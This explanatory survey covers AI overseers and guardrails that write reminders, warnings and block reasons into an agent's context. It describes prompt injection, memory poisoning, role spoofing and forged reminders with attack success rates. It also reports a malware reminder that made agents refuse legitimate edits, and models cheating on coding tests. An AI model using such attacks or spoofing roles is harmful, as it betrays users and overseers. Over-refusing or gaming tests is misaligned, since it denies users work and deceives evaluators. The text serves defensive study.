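# Oversight systems that write into the context of the AI model they oversee

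## How oversight and memory reach a model's context

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. The model searches files, runs commands or sends messages, reads the result, and then chooses its next step. Organisations that deploy such an agent, here called the *working agent*, usually have an *overseer* check it. The overseer may be a fixed program, a second language model or a person. Some overseers only watch and stop actions where necessary, but many also add to the text that the working agent reads, for example with a reminder of the rules, a reason for a refusal or a lesson for next time. These additions can keep the agent working as intended, but they can also carry mistakes and hostile instructions to the model.

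Suppose a housing charity asks an agent to turn a year of tenants' complaints into a public report. The agent has finished its draft and is about to call the tool that posts it on the charity's website. An appendix still lists the names and phone numbers of eleven tenants.

An overseer that spots the appendix can block the tool call, so that nothing goes online. This is a *gate*, and it works whether or not the agent's model would have accepted the objection. The overseer can instead let the agent continue and add a sentence to its context saying that the appendix contains personal data and needs redacting. That sentence is *advisory text*, which works only if the agent acts on it. The overseer can also save a rule (remove contact details before publishing) or a record of the episode, which the surrounding software will show the model when a similar task comes up. Overseers often combine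 these methods, for example by blocking the call, explaining why and storing the explanation.

The effects of an overseer's mistake differ in each case. If the tenants had agreed to be named, for example, a mistaken gate would delay one report, and someone at the charity could look into the delay. Mistaken advice stays in the context, so it may affect every later step of the task. A mistaken stored rule can cause *over-refusal*, the rejection of legitimate requests, for months in tasks whose users have never heard of the original report.

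*How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails* (Parmelee, 2026) gives an example of oversight that advises an agent but never blocks it. The guide shows users of LiveKit's voice-agent software how to build a telephone support agent for a ride-sharing company, with a second model that follows the calls. When the second model detects one of five problems, such as a caller in danger or a fraudulent claim, the software adds a policy message to the agent's context, and the agent reads it at its next turn. This suits phone calls, where pauses are a problem, but the agent has usually answered the remark that triggered the message before the message arrives. In the charity's case, the equivalent warning would come after the phone numbers had gone online.

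### What a model reads, and who puts it there

*Context* is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output. A language model by itself retains nothing of the task between outputs, so the context must contain everything it should take into account each time: instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions, results of earlier tool calls, retrieved documents, and notes from past sessions. The *harness*, the software around the model, runs the tools, stores the files, and puts the context together. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, calls this last job context assembly, which means choosing at run time which texts to include, how to order and rank them, and which to trust.

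These choices affect behaviour. Bousetouane kept the model fixed and gave agents in regulated fields a poor, a structured or a hardened context. Agents with better guardrail text resisted manipulation more, and those with better supporting material hallucinated less. The same evaluation software scored both the contexts and the behaviour, though separately, and Bousetouane works for its maker. The direction of the effect is therefore probably more informative than its size.

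The harness can also remove material from the context, so a warning that an overseer gave at step 10 may be missing at step 200. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, notes that ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and that the user may not be aware of it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, cites earlier work in which standing constraints were lost when a harness compacted the context.

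The harness presents the context as a list of messages, each with a role. In OpenAI's format the role is system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. The application, not the model, sets the role. The role therefore shows how the harness labeled a message, but not necessarily the text's *provenance*, meaning who or what produced it. Developers can submit "assistant" messages that no model generated, and OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that the model should have.

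Three *instruction levels* are enough for most purposes: system text, which holds the application builder's standing instructions; user text; and tool output. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the builder's messages developer messages.

### What authority each level should carry

OpenAI's ranking starts with root rules, which come only from the Model Spec and can't be overridden by any message. Below them are system, developer and user instructions, in that order, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. To apply the ranking, the model should collect every candidate instruction and give each one the level of the message that contains it. It should then discard any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at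 the same level, or looks like a mistake.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The revision adds manipulation by third parties as a named category of risk, and adds a section requiring models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

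For an overseer, a message's position therefore matters at least as much as its wording. A warning about the appendix in a developer message outranks the user's request for publication. The same warning in the error text of a failed tool call formally has no authority unless a higher-level instruction has delegated some to it. Delegation also carries a risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has edited them to include turning off two-factor authentication. The user has in effect given authority to anyone who can edit the wiki. OpenAI wants the assistant to question the odd instructions and ask for confirmation before acting.

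OpenAI's revised Model Spec covers memory in a subsection called "Consider context carefully". According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. The model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. The Spec also limits where the model may use remembered information. For example, if a user once told the model that she was pregnant, it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues.

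Anthropic relies less on a fixed ranking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of how its Claude models should act, names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. Anthropic usually gets the most trust and users the least, but users have some entitlements that operators cannot remove, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses trust. Operators mostly give instructions through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, but they may also insert text partway through a conversation.

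Tool results, documents and search results are not among these parties, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. It should treat reports from subordinate agents the same way. The same would apply to an overseer agent that reports through a tool.

How much Claude trusts a message should also depend on its content. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that are supposedly from Anthropic, and by default it should give only user-level trust to text in the user's turn that is supposedly from the operator. It can be less wary when such text requests more caution, because it would grant that request to a user anyway. This suits honest overseers, who mostly ask for caution. But it also makes a false warning easier to pass off than a false permission, and a false warning may be all an attacker needs to keep the charity's report from ever appearing.

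### Authority as a trained habit

A language model has to learn this ranking in training, because the ranking isn't built into the way the model computes. The harness converts the messages into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers where each message begins and ends, and the model puts every token through the same computation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays OpenAI's own account that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them.

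In an operating system, the processor blocks ordinary programs from performing privileged operations, whatever data they have read. Li, Huang and colleagues argue that coding agents have no such boundary inside them. A single model reads the system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents, and it "cannot tell them apart". Any command it then issues has all the permissions of the user's account. "Cannot" seems a little strong, because role markers help distinguish the sources and models are trained to use them. But models don't always keep the sources separate, and the same training may give influence to text that only looks like a system message. Bousetouane makes the more careful claim that source labels and delimiters reduce the risk, but malicious text may still influence behaviour, so agents also need sandboxing, access control and monitoring.

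Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as intended. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick quotes the same admission from the 2026 revision. Askell and colleagues write that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. The published rankings therefore cannot establish how often a model heeds a given kind of text at a given level, which has to be measured.

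### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers. In direct injection, the attacker can add to the user's input. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page or document and waits for an agent to retrieve it. For example, one of the tenants' letters might contain a line asking AI readers to leave all contact details in.

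*Memory poisoning* means getting false or hostile content into an agent's memory, so that it affects later tasks. It differs from injection mainly in how long the effect lasts. An injected instruction acts while it is in the context, so once the charity's agent has finished, the letter is gone and doesn't affect the next report. But if the harness saves a summary of the session, and the summary records that the charity wants contact details left in, every later report can start from that false premise. By then nobody sees the letter, and the memory looks like something the agent learned from its own experience. Kim and colleagues rank agents by whether they have no memory, keep it for one session, or keep it across sessions. Relying more on memory helps with personalisation and long-term reasoning, but it brings the risks of poisoning and of leaking private data.

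Kim and colleagues attribute memory poisoning to an internal adversary, someone with access to the agent's own components, which they consider the most severe kind of attacker but a less practical one. This classification seems too narrow for agents that write their own memories. A *write path*, the route from a source of text into memory or context, can start with a stranger's letter and run through the agent's own summary, so an attacker can poison memory by injection without access to the agent's components. Memory can also go wrong without an attacker, and a summary that drops an important qualification stays wrong for just as long as a poisoned one. Bousetouane describes one remedy from earlier work, which is to regulate the write path so that the agent stores only the goals, constraints and facts that later decisions need.

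The overseer's own records need the same care. If the overseer saves the blocked draft as a future example, it copies eleven phone numbers into a new place. KIberblick advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for checks of this kind long before language models. In 1972 James Anderson, in a planning study for the US Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, a component that stands between programs and the resources they want to use and rules on every access. Anderson set three requirements:

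1. The monitor is always invoked, with no way around it.
2. Nothing can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For the charity, "always invoked" means the check covers the email tool and the command line as well as the publishing tool, since the agent could send the appendix out through any of them. Protection from tampering means nothing the agent writes or reads can change the check's rules. The requirement that the check be small enough to verify is harder to apply. A ten-line filter for phone numbers is small enough, but it lets through a paragraph that identifies a tenant by street, illness and job. A language model might catch that paragraph, but it has far too many parameters for anyone to verify.

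Advisory text cannot meet the standard, because its effect depends on the model it is meant to restrain. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt satisfy none of the three requirements. A gate that runs outside the agent can at least be hard to bypass and tamper with, even when its decisions are poor. Advice is still useful. A gate can keep the appendix offline, but the charity still has no report, and a sentence about redaction may be all the agent needs to finish the job properly. The risk comes from relying on advice alone to prevent harm.

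### Four questions about an overseer that writes

Anderson's requirements concern the check itself, but when an overseer also writes into the context, its text needs examining too. The main questions are who can write the text, what authority the model gives it, what happens if it is wrong, and what the overseer shares with the agent. The answers are not obvious even for a design as simple as Parmelee's telephone observer.

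The caller has some indirect influence over text that enters the agent's context as a system message. The policy messages come from a fixed set of five, but the software attaches the observing model's free-text analysis to each one, and that analysis is based on what the caller said. The message has high authority because it is a system message, and more because the agent's standing instructions require it to act on any policy alert before continuing normally.

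After a false fraud alert, the agent keeps collecting information much as before, but a false safety emergency alert takes up a human team's time. The software sends each kind of alert at most once per call to keep the context short, so it neither repeats an alert that the agent ignored nor withdraws a mistaken one.

The last question concerns *independence*, the degree to which an overseer's errors have different causes from those of the agent it checks. Two checks catch more together when they fail on different cases. In Parmelee's code the observer and the agent are separate models, but both belong to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and work from the same automatic transcript. If the transcription garbles a threat, neither model receives it. The observer also follows only the caller's side of the conversation, so if the agent read out another passenger's home address, the observer would have no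 record of it unless the caller mentioned it.

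## Reminders that a provider or harness inserts during a conversation

Parmelee's telephone observer delivers its warnings as system messages, which a caller cannot write directly. Anthropic's chat service also sends warnings to its Claude models mid-conversation, but at least one of these warnings arrives inside the user's message. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has attached similar text to the files the model reads. In both products, the overseer's text appears next to text that somebody else wrote, and the model has to tell the two apart.

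### Reminders in the Claude chat apps

Anthropic publishes part of the system prompt that the Claude apps put at the start of every conversation. In the version of 9 November 2026, given in English on the Indonesian-language page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells the model that it may receive reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here presumably to pick out conversations that need a warning. Anthropic names six of these messages. Four seem from their names to concern images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property, one is called a system warning, and the last is for long conversations. The prompt doesn't include the wording of the reminders or the exact conditions that trigger them. The same six names appear in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026),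 dated 1 September.

Anthropic explains only the last of the six, the long-conversation reminder, which it appends to the person's message to help Claude keep to its instructions as a conversation grows. Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. The reminder therefore has the user's instruction level and gets its authority from the system prompt, where it is described in advance. As in OpenAI's example of the company wiki, anyone who can write in the same place can try to use the same authority.

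Outsiders can't check much more than this. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. When the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, it answered that blocks of text for particular features follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence, but this one agrees with Anthropic's.

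Developers who build on Claude can also insert reminders as system messages partway through a conversation. Anthropic is testing a kind that lasts for a single turn. The message then stays in the conversation's history, but the model no longer receives it, so reminders do not pile up. A mistaken warning also stops reaching the model even if nobody notices the mistake, which Parmelee's design does not allow for.

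### System reminders and hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code is a harness that lets a Claude model read files, edit them and run commands. It inserts messages in tags that mark them as system reminders, and many of these are routine. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic fixed a bug that sometimes sent the model the same reminder about deferred tools twice.

Users can add checks of their own through *hooks*, which are actions that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic illustrates them with a hook that stops destructive commands:

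1. The model decides to run a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Before running the command, Claude Code fires an event called PreToolUse and sends the hook a structured description of the call.
2. A matcher checks that the call uses the command line, and an optional condition checks that the command is a deletion. If either check fails, the hook doesn't run.
3. The hook's script reads the full command and looks for the dangerous form of deletion.
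4. If the script finds it, it returns a field called permissionDecision with the value "deny", together with a reason. If it doesn't, it ends without output, and the call goes through the normal permission process. Silence from a hook does not count as approval.
5. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The model reads it at the point where it would otherwise have read the command's output.

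When a hook denies an action, the denial blocks it, and the reason given is advisory text. A hook can also use a separate field to add text to the context without blocking anything.

A hook can run a local script, send a request to a web address, call a tool on a connected server, query a Claude model or start a *subagent*, a secondary agent that handles part of a job. Its text may therefore be a fixed sentence that the programmer wrote in advance, or something that a remote server or another model has just generated. If a Claude model makes the decision, the overseer and the working agent may share blind spots.

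Hooks meet some of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor better than others. Administrators can restrict a session to the hooks they manage, and users cannot switch those off from their own settings. These hooks also apply to subagents. But Anthropic describes a hook's optional condition as best-effort and recommends Claude Code's permission system for rules that must hold. A hook that calls a tool on a server can also fail open, meaning that the agent continues working if the server is not connected or the tool reports an error.

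Hooks can also restore lost instructions. Claude Code fires its session-start event again after it compacts the context, so a hook on that event can reinsert a standing instruction.

### A malware reminder that stopped legitimate edits

One of Claude Code's built-in reminders was about malware. According to *Regression*, a 2026 bug report on GitHub, this reminder accompanied every file read and was still causing subagents to refuse work. (A regression is a fault that returns after a fix.) A programmer who shared the report on the discussion site Hacker News had run into the same problem in Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product, while generating code for an employer.

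According to the programmer, each time the agent read a file, the software added an instruction to check the file for malware. The agent spent time and tokens on the analysis and concluded that the file was harmless. It then took the instruction to mean it must not write or add to any code, and quit. The programmer's side paid for every session that ended this way.

In these sessions, the agent judged the file correctly but mistakenly applied a restriction apparently meant for malicious files to all files. Repeating the instruction after every file may have contributed, because that makes it look like a general rule for the job.

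The design also lacked an independent check for malware. The software attached the reminder to every read, whether or not anything looked suspicious, and left detection to the agent. A separate scanner that blocked edits only to flagged files would have allowed this work, and it might also have caught malware that the agent missed.

Two users' complaints cannot establish how often this happened, but Anthropic also tested the reminder. *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of the company's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an evaluation in which people ask the coding agent for malicious software. In this evaluation, the reminder brought no additional safety benefit for Mythos Preview or the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, though it used tokens and risked mistaken refusals. Anthropic now applies it only where it is effective.

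Another page of the summary, *Claude Code*, reports that Mythos Preview, without the reminder, refused 96.72% of malicious requests and completed 92.75% of the harmless and dual-use tasks (those that could serve either attack or defence). Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the reminder, refused 80.94% and completed 97.47%. Because these are different models, comparing their rates reveals little about the reminder's effect. But Sonnet's high completion rate suggests that the reminder doesn't always stop legitimate work, and that the failures depended on the model, the wording or the use of subagents.

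Anthropic has since moved away from flat "do not do this" rules in Claude Code and now tries to steer its newest models through context. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, explains that these models do better with a shorter prompt. This change fits the malware case, though Shihipar was giving an impression from practice, not an experimental result.

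### Measured effects of warnings

Tests that compare the same model with and without the added text are more informative. The summary's page on Claude Code includes one that used coding problems models could pass only by cheating. Adding an instruction against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview, from 45.0% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6, and from 40.0% to 27.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

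Warnings that depend on a detector are closer to the chat reminders. In its February 2026 test report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes classifiers that look for prompt injection and alert the model. The security company Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that adapts its attempts to the model. The table gives the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, for models without extended thinking. When the attacker gets 200 attempts, a single success among them counts as a successful attack.

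| Task and model | One attempt, without safeguards | One attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, without safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% | 1.7% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 12.8% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 18.8% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
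| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 85.7% | 64.3% |

In coding, the safeguards helped the weakest model most, while the strongest had no successful attacks for them to prevent. In computer use, where the agent operates a screen as a person would, a persistent attacker usually succeeded even with the safeguards. Anthropic expects lower attack success rates in real use, because this attacker was built to defeat Claude in simplified scenarios. The safeguards consist "primarily" of classifiers that alert the model, so other measures may account for part of the effect.

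False alarms also matter, and Anthropic seems to have given them a lot of weight. In a 389-scenario test of web browsing, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 in eleven scenarios without safeguards, one with the older classifiers and three with the newer ones. Anthropic deployed the newer classifiers anyway because they raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic. Given the malware reminder, this looks like a reasonable trade, since a needless warning can stop a legitimate task.

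Anthropic also relies on safeguards to make up for weaknesses in a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, but that safeguards closed the gap in practice. There don't seem to be comparable figures for the six chat reminders, so their effects on tone and refusals remain unknown.

### Why Anthropic's reminders only tighten

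A user can end a message with tagged text that claims to come from Anthropic and looks just like one of its reminders. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic warns Claude about this and tells it to treat tagged content in the user's turn with caution, especially when that content encourages Claude to act against its values. Anthropic also promises never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values.

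This rule is useful because Claude can apply it without knowing who wrote the text. If Anthropic keeps its promise, any reminder that grants a permission must be fake, however well someone has copied the tags.

A drawback of the rule is that Anthropic cannot use a reminder to withdraw an earlier one that was a mistake. Suppose the cybersecurity warning fires in a harmless conversation. A second reminder withdrawing it would reduce Claude's restrictions, so Claude should distrust that reminder. Restrictions can therefore build up over a conversation and are hard to lift. A warning that lasts for only one turn avoids this problem because nobody has to withdraw it.

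The rule offers little protection against a forged reminder that tightens Claude's limits, since genuine reminders also do this and the constitution already makes Claude less wary of requests for caution. A user who forges such a reminder mostly obstructs their own request. The risk is greater when the text comes from someone else. For example, someone who wants a tenant's complaint ignored might hide a forged warning in the tenant's letter. If a worker at the housing charity then pastes the letter into a chat, Claude might refuse to summarise it, and the worker would probably blame an overcautious model.

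Other parts of the Opus 5 prompt could either limit or increase the effect of a mistaken warning. Claude should help by default and decline only when helping would create a "concrete, specific risk of serious harm", which an unsupported warning does not establish. But Claude should also say less when a conversation "feels risky or off", and once it has refused something on child-safety grounds, it must treat all later requests in that conversation with extreme caution. A false alarm that leads to such a refusal could therefore affect the rest of the conversation.

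No published experiment appears to have tested forged reminders that tighten limits. The malware case suggests that they could work, because agents there stopped legitimate work in response to a genuine reminder, even after finding the file harmless. A convincing forgery would presumably have the same effect.

In Claude Code, the malware reminder arrived in tool output, along with a file's contents. Claude is supposed to treat instructions in tool output as information, so the reminder could work only if the model made an exception for text in the right tags. A file can contain the same tags, so whether a forged reminder succeeds depends on how well the model tracks the source of each passage.

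### How models infer who is speaking

The harness starts each message with a marker and a role name, which reliably identify the message's source. The software converts any imitation marker typed into a message into ordinary text, so only the harness can produce a real one. The model could work out the role of any passage by looking back to the last real marker. Even a very small network could do this, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. But in ordinary training data, writing style and layout almost always indicate the same role as the marker, so a model can learn to rely on them instead.

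In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this inside the models. They placed identical web text in the tags of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a *role probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations which role the model assigns to each token. Because the text was the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

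They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation carried user tags. In a larger test on four models, user-style text still registered as user text at 76% to 88% when its tags marked it as tool output. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*.

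Role confusion also affected what models did. Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful requests. This raised the compliance rates of six OpenAI models from at most 4% each to an average of about 60%. When another model rewrote the fabricated reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so compliance evidently did not depend on the quality of the reasons.

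In a second experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same over 1,000 attempts, while the text around it varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. Some of the surrounding texts stated that the command came from the user, and these caused the most confusion.

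Ye and colleagues also found that the later text appeared in the context, the less it registered as system text, and that adding system tags made no difference. If this holds generally, a genuine system message halfway through a long conversation may carry less weight than its role implies. They probed only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so Claude may differ.

### Role spoofing in commercial models

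Edelman and colleagues studied *role spoofing*, in which text in a tool's output imitates both a user's style and the markers around a user's message. They wanted to test whether a model would treat such text as the user's own words, separately from whether it would do something harmful, so they drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of ordinary jobs, such as forwarding an email or changing a calendar. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model they tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

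They also used AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, to compare how often each model carried out a malicious task when the request came from the real user and when it came from spoofed text. A ratio of the two rates near 100% means the model gave both sources about the same authority.

| Model | Ratio | Real user asked | Spoofed text asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
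| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 34.8% | 22.0% |

These tests gave the attacker an advantage because the spoofed text reached the model unfiltered. A real tool may remove or alter suspicious characters first.

Even so, the rates are hard to reconcile with the near-zero figures that some models achieve on other injection tests. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to models resisting many injections by recognising familiar attacks, without tracking where the text came from. They argue that this kind of defence is harmful because a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning. Similarly, a model that learns to distrust anything resembling a reminder will probably heed genuine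 reminders less.

Models also differ in the cues they follow. Edelman and colleagues showed models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong when only the style was misleading, but imitation markers misled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes when the style was misleading than when the markers were.

### Training and detection

Training a model against forgeries helps mostly against similar forgeries. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-27B against misleading style and another against imitation markers. Each copy did very well on new forgeries of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained on markers was no better at resisting misleading style. The copy trained on style reached at most 36.2% accuracy on a few kinds of imitation marker and did not improve on imitations of Qwen's own markers.

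A two-layer toy model suggests why. After training on misleading style, it stopped attending to the content of messages and instead attended to the nearest role name, whether or not a real marker came before that name.

Detection worked better, because the harness has a record of each message's true role and can compare it with the role the model assigns. Edelman and colleagues first asked the model who had sent each passage. This was accurate but expensive, and attackers could defeat it by anticipating the question. When they did, one model identified almost none of the spoofed passages and another only a quarter.

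They then trained role probes on conversations made of random tokens. These probes separated spoofed from clean text almost perfectly, even for the attacks that had defeated direct questioning. At a false alarm rate of 1% or less, they outperformed probes trained on examples of real injections. The role probes cannot detect injections that don't impersonate anyone.

A probe reads the model's activations, so only the model's provider, or someone running an open model, can use one. The housing charity could not add one to a commercial chat service. The tested version also would not solve the problem of forged reminders, because it checks whether text in a tool's output registers in the model as something other than tool output. In the Claude apps, genuine and forged long-conversation reminders both appear in the user's message, so they have the same formal role. To tell them apart, the service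 would have to record which characters it had added.

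## Guardrails that tell an agent why its action was blocked

A Claude Code hook can block a command and then show the model a reason. Many research systems use this combination as their main defence. Researchers usually call such a system a *guardrail*, meaning an overseer that checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. Blocking the action prevents the harm, and the reason should help the agent find an acceptable way to finish its task. Several experiments from 2026 can be used to estimate how much the block and the reason each contribute.

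### The block-and-revise loop

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, use a plain version of the loop for agents that operate a desktop computer:

1. The agent proposes its next action, such as a click or a short series of keystrokes.
2. The guardrail, a second language model, receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.
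3. If the label is "allowed", the action runs. Otherwise the software holds it back and gives the agent a brief explanation written by the guardrail.
4. The agent proposes a revised action from the same state, and the guardrail checks the revision too.
5. After three rejected proposals, the run ends and counts as a failure.

They tested the loop on 45 tasks with harmless instructions and a hazard in the environment. In one, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the agent can take a shortcut that also deletes other browsing history. Without a guardrail, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With a guardrail based on Gemini 3 Pro, the agent still completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and two ran out of retries. The guardrail corrected one unsafe run and halted another, but it also halted a run that would have succeeded.

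Poor detection probably explains most of this. The same guardrail labelled 79.9% of actions correctly in a separate test, but only about half of the actions from these hazardous tasks. When a guardrail approves an unsafe action, the agent gets no explanation.

The loop worked better on simpler mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked proposed tool calls for invalid arguments, skipped steps and needless repetition. Its software combines any objections into one message, allows two retries, and then blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, adding the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and 2 of 429 successful tasks into failures. A complaint about a missing user ID makes the correction almost obvious, which may explain the good result. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the guardrails, generated the test scenarios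 and graded the outcomes, so the guardrails and the grader probably agreed more often than independent judges would.

### Who writes the reason

Guardrails often return the reason for a block as tool output. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) puts the explanation where the result of the blocked call would have been. Tool output has little authority over the agent, which suits a reason better than a reminder because the agent can use a fact about its mistake without treating it as an instruction.

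MetaPermit also restricts who can influence the wording. A language model answers five multiple-choice questions about the proposed call, such as whether the user's request justifies its arguments. A fixed list of rules turns the answers into a verdict, and each rule has its own feedback. Suppose a user wants to refund Bob, but the list of transactions contains a planted instruction to pay Eve. The model marks the recipient as unjustified, and the matching rule blocks the payment and sends the agent a warning that the user never specified this recipient. The agent can then pay Bob. An attacker might still manipulate the model's answers, but would struggle to insert new text into the warning.

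In OSGuard, by contrast, a model writes the explanation after reading a screen that may show other people's text, so hostile content could get into the guardrail's message.

Explaining why an action was blocked can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes how an agent can infer from the wording of a refusal that a protected file exists, and then tell an attacker, without ever opening the file.

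### Optional advice and an enforced gate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of advice from the effect of a gate in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They studied guardrails that use a *world model*, here a language model that predicts the results of a proposed action. In their example, which closely resembles the housing charity's problem, an agent is about to publish a report that still contains private identifiers.

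In their notation, *x* is the agent's context, *a* the action it proposes, and π the agent's model. *W* is the world model, *P* the safety rules it receives, and *h* how many steps ahead it looks. They compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent simply chooses an action: *a* = π(*x*). It may notice the identifiers by itself, or it may publish them.
- With optional advice, the agent can ask for a prediction, *r* = *W*(*x*, *a*, *P*; *h*), and then choose again with the prediction in its context: *a*′ = π(*x*, *a*, *r*). It may read a warning about the identifiers and publish anyway.
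- With an enforced gate, the software obtains the prediction *r* whether or not the agent wants it, and a rule *G* turns it into a decision: *b* = *G*(*r*). If *b* blocks the action, the agent receives the feedback and must propose another, which goes through the same check.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6-Terra, Qwen3.5-27B, and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. By default, the same model served as both agent and world model, so the overseer had little independence from the agent.

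One test environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office tasks with limits on which tools and records an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety adherence score, from 0 to 100, falls as the agent oversteps these limits. A separate completion score gives full or partial credit for meeting the task's requirements. An agent that does nothing oversteps no limits, so the safety score means little without the completion score.

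The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. Its most useful measure here is confirmed safe success, the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and passes the safety checks.

### What the advice and the gate achieved

The table gives the results on the digital tasks.

| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, gate |
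|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate raised safety for every model, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Advice made little difference and lowered safety for two of the four models. The gate was less reliable in the household tasks, where it raised Gemini's confirmed safe success from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the other three models did slightly or clearly worse with it.

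Small differences in these results may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's confirmed safe success in the household tasks was 27.5% without the option of advice and 22.0% with it, but it never consulted the world model, so the content of the advice cannot have caused the drop. Qwen's safety score on the digital tasks was also lower with advice. That drop is more credible because it recurred when Gemini and DeepSeek models made the predictions.

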